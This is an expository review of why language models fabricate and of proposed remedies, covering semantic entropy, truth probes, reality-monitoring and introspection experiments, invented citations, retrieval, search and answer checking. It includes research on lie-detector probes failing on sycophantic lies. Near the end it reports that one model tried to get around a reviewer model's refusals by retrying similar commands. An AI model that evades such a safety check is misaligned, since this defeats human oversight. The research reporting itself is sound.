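A model's uncertainty can also show up in its answers when we ask the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues measure this with semantic entropy, which in its simpler form needs only the model's text:

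1. The program asks the model the same question about ten times.
2. It groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Kalai have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

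Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, scored 0.691. Grouping answers by meaning sometimes goes wrong. For example, the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question when the year was enough.

Semantic entropy works best for detecting unstable errors, many of which count as semantic illusions. For example, one model sometimes named the target of the drug sotorasib correctly and sometimes didn't. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

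It also performed poorly in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, with an average AUROC of about 0.53 for separating answerable from unanswerable questions. One likely reason is that a model that declines every time is as consistent as one that always gives the right answer.

### Wrong answers that look like knowledge

A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is relying on an association it learned from text that often mentions the two together, not just picking a plausible city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such errors look much like knowledge inside the network, because the same process of recall produces both.

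The researchers had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences and sorted its errors by how much each depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they blocked the network's final position from reading the name and recorded how much the predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For example, the model made an unassociated error when it named Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, an obscure person.

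They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. They also trained the model to decline to answer where it would otherwise make one kind of error, while still giving its correct answers.

| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7,381 | 1,406 |
| AUROC of probes on the internal state | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |
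| AUROC of the answer's probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Declined after training on that kind of error | 82% | 33% |

The model's probability for its answer did not help detect errors caused by misleading associations, because the association concentrates the probability on a few candidates. Comparing several answers doesn't help much either, since the model tends to repeat the same one. These are confident errors, like those in Guo and Li's proof, but the errors in the proof come from a shortage of memory.

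Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors in this test, but they were concentrated on popular subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so associated errors made up about 29% of the errors on those subjects. People probably ask chatbots about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, which would make associated errors more common in ordinary use than in this test.

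Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers is expected, because the researchers selected associated errors for relying on the name as heavily as a typical correct answer does. But the two also resembled each other in measurements that the sorting didn't use, such as how strongly the early layers represented the name. The experiment covered only sentence completion in two fairly small models, and Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether asking a model about its confidence would help.

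Associated errors are also closer to clinical confabulation than an invented birthday is. Many of Dalla Barba's patients placed real events in the wrong time or context, much as a model does when it places Obama's birth in Chicago. Unassociated errors are more like answers to questions about Princess Lolita, which most patients decline to answer.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Source monitoring doesn't establish truth in people either, so this finding is less damaging to the monitoring account than it sounds. A network that registers whether it is drawing on knowledge about a subject has part of what a source check needs, but it seems to lack a reliable way to distinguish a fact about Obama's birth from a strong association with his name.

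### Detectors that fail outside their training

A probe's success on one set of questions doesn't show that it has found a general signal of truth. It may have learned something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. For example, models often assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a probe could score well by tracking probability. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates truth from probability by giving a model examples in which a scoring rule rewards false answers. The model then assigns higher probability to false answers, and a probe that tracks probability will classify them as true. The paper also reports that many probes miss false statements when a model plays a character who rejects the facts.

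*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes on Llama-3.3-70B transfer between different kinds of truth and lying. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the network contained a signal common to all of them that narrower training didn't find.

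These results concern lies more than fabrications. Unlike a lying model, which has the right answer available, a model that fabricates may have nothing to compare its answer with. But detectors of ordinary wrong answers have a similar weakness. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) finds that trained detectors generalise poorly to new subjects. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a detector trained on internal states also did worse on questions from a different set than the one it was trained on.

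Misleading patterns in a model's training data cause a more serious problem. Suppose most people with a certain surname in the training text come from one city. A model may then confidently place a stranger with that surname there. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on artificial data with weak or strong patterns of this kind and tested detection methods, including probes on the internal state. When the patterns were strong, most of the methods lost much of their precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A model with 1.7 billion weights had the same problem. Better training of the detector may not help, because a misleading pattern can produce the same confident state in the model as a fact does.

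### Unused signals and missing ones

For most errors about obscure subjects, the model seems to have an internal warning signal that it doesn't use. Probes separated unassociated errors from correct answers very well, and these made up 84% of the errors in the test by Cheang and colleagues. Training also got the model to decline most of the questions that led to these errors, so the model could use the information too. The large effect of inviting models to say "I don't know" is further evidence of an unused signal.

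However, the model trained to decline unassociated errors also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, and it declined only 28% of associated errors. If those rates held for all 12,293 sentences, it would avoid about 6,450 of its 8,787 errors and lose about 1,030 of its 3,506 correct answers. About 49% of the answers it still gave would be wrong, down from 71%.

On unanswerable questions, Nguyen and colleagues reduced wrong choices between answering and abstaining from 31% to 19% by reading signals the model already had. About two fifths of the wrong choices therefore occurred because the model failed to use available information. The rest may have occurred because the model lacked the information or because the method read it imperfectly. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because a model should sometimes decline a question that is answerable in principle.

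The evidence that models lack an internal signal of not knowing is strongest for associated errors, such as the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Probes detected these errors only slightly better than chance, and training the model to decline them mostly failed. Larger models may separate facts from associations more clearly, but most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights. In the models tested, a stricter standard for answering would do little to prevent the Obama error, because the model is about as confident in it as in a fact. The model would need better information about the particular claim, either from within the network or from an outside source.

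## Whether models can tell where their content came from

Suppose a model is helping a nurse write up a consultation, and its notes list a penicillin allergy. The patient may have mentioned the allergy, or the model may have assumed it a few lines earlier. A signal that the model doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy could warn it when it makes the assumption. But once the assumption is in the text, the model may treat it as something the patient said, unless it can also tell where it came from.

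In a conversation, markers in the text show which words came from the user and which came from the model. But there is usually no record of where a fact learned in training came from.

### Words from the user and words from the model

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test that psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people. The model works through pairs of related words. For half of the pairs, the user supplies both words and the model copies the second. For the other half, the second word is blank and the model makes one up. The model then judges whether each second word was "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

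The researchers tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. These models came out between December 2024 and April 2025 and are old and fairly small by current standards.

When the question came straight after the pair, all six models correctly attributed their own words every time. The blank was still in the text, however, which makes this result less impressive. Most of the models also tended to answer "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would be right about all of its own words. The smallest Gemma model correctly attributed only 48% of the user's words in one version of this test. In another version, 63% of the time it wrote a different word from the one it was supposed to copy. If a model has replaced the user's word with its own, neither answer about the source is quite right.

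In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. The researchers then gave them the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from. In some runs, the models received feedback on each answer. Averaged over all runs, they correctly identified the source of 66.4% of the user's words and 47.6% of their own. Random guessing would give 50%.

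| | User's words | Model's own words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Feedback made the models much better at recognising their own words and much worse at recognising the user's, so the average of the two, in the last column, hardly changed. Feedback mainly made the models less inclined to answer "external" and didn't help them tell the two sources apart.

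The averages hide large differences between models. The researchers compared models using d′ (d-prime), which measures how well a model separates the two sources, regardless of any bias toward one answer. A score of 0 is chance performance, and a perfect score on the shorter lists would be about 2.8. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.0 on the shorter lists, and feedback raised this to 2.3. With feedback, the smallest Gemma model's score fell to −0.95. Its answers were wrong too often to be random guesses, so it seems to have partly separated the two kinds of word but swapped their labels.

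The models' confidence was almost no guide to whether they were right. On the six-point scale, they were 0.06 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points less confident with feedback. Llama 3.3 became more accurate with feedback on the shorter lists, but it was then more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one in only about 34% of comparisons. This was partly because its confidence differed between the user's words and its own. Among the user's words alone, its confidence became a better guide.

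During the "delay" in this experiment, the earlier pairs remained in the conversation, so a simple text search could have answered every question, whereas a person would have to rely on memory. However, the researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default. If the longest conversations exceeded it, the models would have lost access to the early pairs, and some of their errors would reflect missing text instead of poor monitoring.

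Six models are also too few to show how performance depends on size. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, did best. Llama 4 is larger but uses only about 17 billion weights for any one token, and it did no better than some smaller models. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of weights in use matters more than the total. If so, larger current models may do much better, but the study didn't test any.

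### How people do on similar tests

People also make mistakes on such tests, mostly in the same direction as the models did after a delay. *Monitoring what is real* reports an experiment in which 45 young adults studied familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes with the second word missing so that they had to supply it. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. According to Ranjan and colleagues, people's accuracy on tests like this is usually well above chance but far from perfect. Most of the models were less accurate than that after a delay.

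The people in this experiment were worse at identifying words they had imagined when they had heard the pairs than when they had read them, probably because saying a word silently to oneself resembles hearing it more than reading it. This fits the source-monitoring framework, which predicts more mistakes when two sources have similar features. A language model's own words and the user's are even more alike, because both reach the network as the same kind of tokens. They differ only in their position, the markers around them and how predictable they were.

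Confidence can be a poor guide in people too. In an earlier study that used the same word lists as Ranjan and colleagues, people were as sure of their wrong judgements about imagined words as of their right ones. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) describes a related error in perception, in which healthy, awake people mistake something they imagined for something they saw.

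Feedback may help people more than it helped the models. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, found that feedback on accuracy made people better at identifying imagined memories and at judging how well they had done. But that study compared feedback on accuracy with feedback on speed, whereas the models were tested with feedback and without it.

People who think of a closely related word are more likely to believe later that someone presented it, perhaps because it came to mind with little effort. But how closely the words were related had almost no effect on the models' judgements of the source, and the models were slightly better at copying the user's words when they were closely related.

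### Words placed in a model's mouth

A developer can write part of a model's reply and let the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. This makes it possible to test whether a model recognises which words it chose itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports a test of this kind on nine Claude models, which Anthropic first published in 2025:

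1. The model reads a sentence, and the user asks what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher fills in the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually replies that it was an accident.
4. The researcher repeats the test but adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal state while it reads the sentence, before the reply. The model now often replies that it meant to say "bread".

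Lindsey found the pattern for a word by recording the model's internal state just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracting the average state for other words.

Adding the pattern for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" after the reply. These controls suggest that the model compares the word in its reply with something it computed earlier, which Lindsey calls its intention. If the model only reread the sentence and checked whether "bread" was a likely response, changing its earlier state should have made less difference.

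The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weak or absent in the other seven models. A related test on the same models shows more clearly how unreliable such abilities are. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their internal state, and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept in only about 20% of trials, though it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Models with only pretraining showed no net ability to do this.

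Lindsey acknowledges that nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use, that each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and that the mechanisms could be shallow. In the "bread" test, the model might only be checking how likely the word was, given its earlier predictions. Such a check is useful even if it is nothing like human introspection, but it might not work for other kinds of content.

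Later studies found similar abilities in other models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen. It almost always denied that a concept had been injected. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied the injection, a signal of the injection was present in the network, though it weakened in the final layers. As with ignorance, models may have information about the source of their content that their answers don't reflect.

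In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) examined the comparison with earlier intentions more directly. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked the model whether someone else had written those words. Across five such topics, it gave a probability of 56% to 99% that someone had.

The researchers next replaced what the network had stored while reading the question with what it stores for a question specifically about haggis. The probability fell below 1% for four of the topics and to 16% for the fifth. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it needs to report on it. The reverse swap could make the model wrongly report that someone else had begun an answer it had written.

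Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that models also rely on more superficial clues. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejected. When asked afterwards whether it had written the text, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing text that it had written. With stronger prompting, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

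Claude models noticed more insertions after another model had rephrased the text, which suggests that they were relying partly on style. Some models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the work, including most of its own successes. Like people, these models seem to infer the source from the available clues, some of which are misleading.

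### Why a fabrication would pass the same check

A check that compares words with a model's intentions can show whether the model wrote them, but not whether they have any support. A made-up birthday would pass because the model intended to give a date.

We can see this in a measure that G. and Lindsey use for a different, automatic form of recognition. They found that a model becomes less certain about what comes next after a token that was more surprising than it should have expected. The measure is:

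relative excess surprise = (S − H) / H

S is the token's surprise, or negative log probability. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average surprise of tokens drawn from that prediction. If H is 1 and someone inserts a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a million, S is about 13.8, which exceeds H by 12.8.

Now suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays and draws one. If each date is a single token, S and H both equal the logarithm of 365, or about 5.9. The excess is therefore zero, meaning the invented date is no more surprising than the model should have expected. The high entropy would reveal that the date was a guess, but it reflects the model's ignorance of the birthday, not who wrote the date.

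Recognising its own words could still help a model later in a conversation. If the nurse's assistant could identify the penicillin allergy as something it had introduced, it could look for evidence. It would also need a record that the allergy was only an assumption, since a model's own statements can also be well supported.

### Reasons made up afterwards

The injection in Lindsey's experiment led a model to accept "bread" as its own word, and the model made up a reason for having thought of it. The reason was so odd that the model withdrew it, but in another case the reason was plausible enough for the model to state it with confidence. Neither reason could have been the real one, since the word came from the researcher.

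Models also invent reasons when nobody has interfered with them. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schoolbooks teach this method, and the training text describes it many times. That text doesn't describe the method the network uses, so the model had no correct explanation to imitate.

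Healthy people do something similar. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. They handed each person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details that only that face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

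In both this experiment and the one with "bread", someone replaces a choice and asks about it. By default, the Claude models did better than these people at noticing the replacement. But a random word stands out much more than a photograph of a different woman who looks roughly similar, so this doesn't show that models monitor their choices better than people do.

Choice blindness suggests that healthy people mostly notice only obvious mismatches between what they intended and what they got. If a result seems plausible, they tend to accept it as what they intended and construct reasons for it from whatever is in front of them. Invented reasons therefore don't show that models lack a check that healthy people have. People are fairly good at telling whether they packed a suitcase or only thought about it, but they have much less access to the causes of their preferences.

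This also limits the comparison with patients. A patient who invents a reason for being in hospital makes an error that healthy people rarely make, since they know why they are there. But healthy people commonly misdescribe processes they cannot observe, and a model that misdescribes its own arithmetic is making that kind of error.

### Why training leaves no record of its sources

A model usually can't look up where it learned a fact, because ordinary training doesn't store that information. Pretraining only adjusts each weight slightly after every batch of text. In the simplest version, a weight ends up as:

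final weight = starting weight − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Each g is the slope of the penalty for one batch, meaning how quickly the penalty would rise if the weight increased, and η (eta) sets the size of the steps. The weight contains only the sum of the steps. If it has risen by 0.7, one batch might have added 0.3 and another 0.4, or one might have added 0.9 and another subtracted 0.2, and the final number would be the same either way. The billions of weights in a large model could in principle preserve some traces of individual documents between them, but the procedure doesn't label those traces with a source.

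Such labels would also seldom improve the model's predictions. It can predict the next word of an article about penguins without knowing which website the article came from, and the text may not include the website's name. Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to attach sources to facts, but developers can train it to do so.

A fact that appears in thousands of documents may also have no single source to record. Each document makes the model slightly more likely to state the fact, and the model might have learned it just as well without any one of them. Measuring exactly what one document contributed would require retraining the model without it, which takes far too much computation to do for every claim.

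Sometimes a text names its source, as in "according to the 2021 census". A model can learn this phrase along with the figure that follows, but it learns the connection in the same way as any other fact, so it can later attach the phrase to the wrong figure or to one it made up. When asked where it learned something, a model can therefore do little more than name a plausible source. People often forget where they learned a fact too, but they once had the experience of reading or hearing it, while a model never had such an experience to remember.

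### Invented references

An invented reference is a particularly clear failure of this sort, because a reference is a statement about a source. A model that writes a reference from its weights has to produce an author, a title, a journal and a year that belong together, and the cited work must also support the claim.

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to works that don't exist from references to real works with wrong details. The second kind is closer to a source error in people, since the model has learned something about a real work but combined it with the wrong author or date. The paper cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in articles from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. Two thirds were entirely made up, and all 100 had errors in several details.

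Some parts of an invented reference can have more support than others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which invented references always combined a real journal with a nonexistent article. This makes sense if repetition matters, because a journal's name appears in every reference to its articles, while most article titles appear only a few times.

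The same paper describes a test in which older models suggested references for passages from machine learning papers. About two thirds of the suggestions were real. Here too, the models tended to replace something specific with something common, as the real suggestions were much more famous than the works originally cited, with a median of 1,326 more citations.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited ten models and found that the share of invented references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references than most of the others, so it may have done well partly by leaving out those it was less likely to get right. *GhostCite* (2026) found a wider range among 13 models, from 14.2% for a DeepSeek model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Letting the models search online didn't consistently lower these rates. Neither audit covers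 the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

Some invented references reach published work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. These figures depend on people as well as models, since authors and reviewers failed to check the references.

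Even a correct reference doesn't show where a model learned a claim. The model may have learned the claim from news articles and the paper's title from other papers' reference lists, then combined them because they fit. The paper might exist but not support the claim, and an audit that only checks whether references are real would still count the reference as correct.

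## Remedies that correct the model from outside

If models fabricate because nothing corrects them while they write, developers can supply the correction. They can give a model evidence before it writes, or test what it has written and send the errors back to it.

### Retrieval and search

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way of providing evidence in advance. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions from its own treatment guidelines:

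1. A program cuts the guidelines into short passages.
2. A network called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors.
3. When a nurse asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too.
4. The program finds the passages whose vectors are most like the question's.
5. It puts those passages in the chatbot's context with the question, and usually an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
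6. The chatbot writes its answer.

A common measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a passage's vector d:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. If q is (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (1, 0) scores 0.6, so the program ranks the first passage higher. The score reflects what a passage is about, so a high-scoring passage can be about the right drug without giving the dose for a child.

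With a search tool, the model writes a query, a program runs it, and the results enter the context. The model can then open a page or try another query. This partly answers the active-inference critique, because the model's own output now determines what evidence it gets next.

With either method, a page that gives Adam Kalai's birthday should concentrate the model's probability on one date instead of spreading it over the whole calendar, much as a clear sound would have helped the woman in the dark hall locate her phone. But the model receives this evidence before it writes, so if it then misreads the page, it gets no signal that it has made an error.

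### The same models with and without search

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested two models both ways. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test has to cite a source for every factual claim.

The researchers used 100 conversations each for law, research and medicine, and sampled up to five claims from every answer. They counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support the claim. In programming, they counted an answer as a hallucination if it used a package, function or argument that doesn't exist.

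| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Claude did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

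These rates are much higher than the rate of fabrication in the sense used here, because a true claim also fails the test if it has the wrong page number or if its source supports it only in part. The questions are also deliberately hard, and search has less to correct on easier material. In the hallucination-rate charts in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5's thinking version had error rates of 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% on three sets of open-ended factual questions without browsing, and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it. On HalluHard, the same version had a rate of 64.8% without search. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions were asked and how strictly the answers were judged.

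Both models in the table date from late 2025. Current models are at least better at finding information. On BrowseComp, a test of finding facts by browsing the web, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 91.5% and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%. BrowseComp doesn't measure whether a long answer sticks to what the pages say, and most of the problems in HalluHard were failures to do that.

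### Real sources that don't support the claim

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted nonexistent or wrongly cited sources separately from unsupported content. With search, Claude's rate of bad references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Unsupported content fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2, so about half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what the cited paper supported.

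One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then have only a title and an abstract, and it fills in the methods and results with what such papers usually contain. This is the gap-filling that predictive accounts describe, except that the gap is now the part of the source the model couldn't read.

*HalluHard* can't show at which step of a longer process a claim stopped matching its source. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced this in three "deep research" systems, in which several models divide the work of writing a cited report. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. For 20 tasks, they sampled 110 to 200 sentences from most components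 and checked each sentence only against what that component had received. A sentence failed if its input didn't support it, if it relied on uncited input, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

Components that worked on one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In MS-Agent, the searcher summarised single pages with a mistake rate of 0.9%, even though it ran on GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the system. The component that wrote the chapters ran on a larger model, GPT-5 mini, and 61.6% of its sentences contained mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher summarised all the results of a query together and had a mistake rate of 62.0%.

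Many of these failures were lost citations, which are much less serious than invented facts. About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose at the orchestrator, and roughly 31% of those were content that the orchestrator's input didn't support. These figures are approximate because a model judged the errors, and it agreed exactly with human judges on only 76% of 50 sentences. Still, the difference between 0.9% and 62% is far too large to be explained by the model's misjudgments.

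A system can also fail earlier, by not finding the right document. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) separates this failure from the misreporting of retrieved documents in a small research agent. When the model received 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, more of its cited claims were supported. But at both settings it cited only about 40% of the relevant sources, because the retrieval step hadn't found the others.

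Augenstein notes that what a model learned in pretraining can override the correct page even when it is in the model's context. In predictive processing terms, the model receives the signal but gives it too little weight. This problem needs a different remedy from a failed search, because adding more pages won't help if the model underweights them too.

Models can also repeat their own errors during a conversation. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references they gave in the first turn on research questions appeared again in later turns. Grounding relies on the context being better evidence than the model's expectations, and the model's own mistakes make the context less reliable.

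### Checking the answer afterwards

A check on the finished answer supplies something closer to a real prediction error. The program that Fan and colleagues used for scoring shows how it can work:

1. A model picks out the individual claims in an answer, with the source cited for each.
2. For each claim, it searches the web up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence.
3. The program fetches the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and keeps about 1,500 words of the most relevant parts.
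4. A model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the whole claim.

The program agreed with two human checkers on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The checkers agreed with each other on 92.5% of content, so some of the program's disagreement with them reflects cases that are hard to judge.

At 88% accuracy, the program is more useful for choosing which claims a person should check than for deleting claims automatically. Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, and the program is right 88% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 44 of the 50 unsupported claims, but also 114 supported ones, so deleting everything flagged would remove more than two good claims for each bad one. Fan and colleagues' checkers needed around 10 hours for about 120 claims, or about five minutes each. At that rate, a person could check the 158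 flagged claims in about 13 hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000, but would miss the six unsupported claims that the program didn't flag.

Running code can test some claims without documents. An agent that calls a nonexistent function, such as `pandas.read_jsonl`, gets an error message. This is the closest any remedy comes to the floor under the man on the stairs, because the error doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But code can run without an error and still be wrong, as when a program uses the wrong tax rate. An invented package name is more dangerous, because an attacker who guesses the name can publish a harmful package under it, and the installation will then succeed.

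Proof checkers such as Lean do something similar for mathematics. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how the author came up with it. This matters most for new results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. A retrieval system would have returned 240, and a program that checked the new claim against published papers would have marked it unsupported. A proof can establish the result without a published source. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the English one.

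Most statements in ordinary writing can't be run like code or proved like a theorem, so another model or a person has to review them. De Boer and colleagues compare this review to reality testing in therapy, where patients learn to ask whether others perceive what they do. They suggest having models critique one another's answers, but they base this on the analogy and don't report a trial.

A second language model is a weaker check than a friend who hears no voice, because the friend uses her own ears while the model has often learned from much the same text as the first. If two models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%, and they will give the same wrong answer even less often. If they share misconceptions, they could give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions. A second model with no documents or tools adds another prediction but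 little evidence. It is much more useful when it can open the cited page, as Fan and colleagues' program does.

The first model also has to act on the correction. OpenAI's coding agents work with Auto-review, a second model that blocks commands it judges unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and that Astra never did. That test concerned safety, but a model told that a source doesn't support its claim could respond similarly, by rewording the claim and keeping the source.

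A human reviewer can check facts in ways no model can, such as by phoning the patient or looking in the filing cabinet. But people are slow, and they often don't check, as the invented references in published papers show.

### Lowering the temperature

A cheaper idea is to make the model less random. Temperature, written T, changes the probability p of each token like this:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

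Sampling at a temperature (T) near zero removes errors that come from an unlucky draw, but if the model ranks a wrong answer first, it will give that answer every time. For example, if a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, these become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at T = 0.5, and as T approaches zero the model always gives the first answer. If that answer is right, accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, but if the second answer is right, accuracy falls from 30% to zero.

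A model might give the most likely date for a stranger's birthday a probability of 1%. At zero temperature, it gives that date every time and is almost always wrong. It also looks more reliable, because its answers no longer vary and semantic entropy depends on that variation.

Fan and colleagues measured how temperature affects hallucination. The rates for GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, were 77.1%, 77.2% and 77.5% at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1. Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 60.0% at 0 and 59.6% at 1. They also cite Omar and colleagues' 2025 study of clinical decisions, in which setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

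The comparison of temperature with precision, or with the dopamine that may regulate it, fails for a related reason, which is that temperature can never change which token is most probable. In the altered fairy tale of Goldilocks and the Four Bears, suppose the model's stored knowledge favours "three" over "four" by 8 to 1, and the supplied text favours "four" by 4 to 1. Together they favour "three" by 2 to 1. Doubling the weight on the text, as higher precision would, squares its odds to 16 to 1, so "four" is now favoured by 2 to 1. Halving the temperature instead squares the combined odds, so the wrong answer, "three", is favoured even more strongly, by 4 to 1.

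Dopamine is also far more complicated than a single setting like temperature. De Boer and colleagues point out that it acts through five types of receptor and affects brain regions differently. They describe a 1990 network model in which a dopamine-like change made the whole network better at separating signal from noise. Lowering a language model's temperature does not improve the network in this way.

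### Whether we have to live with fabrication

De Boer and colleagues conclude that reducing errors often means strengthening a system's controls and leaving its generative process alone, and that people will have to keep overseeing the system. A stronger reading of the predictive view is that some fabrication is unavoidable in a system that predicts, so we should accept it and design around it.

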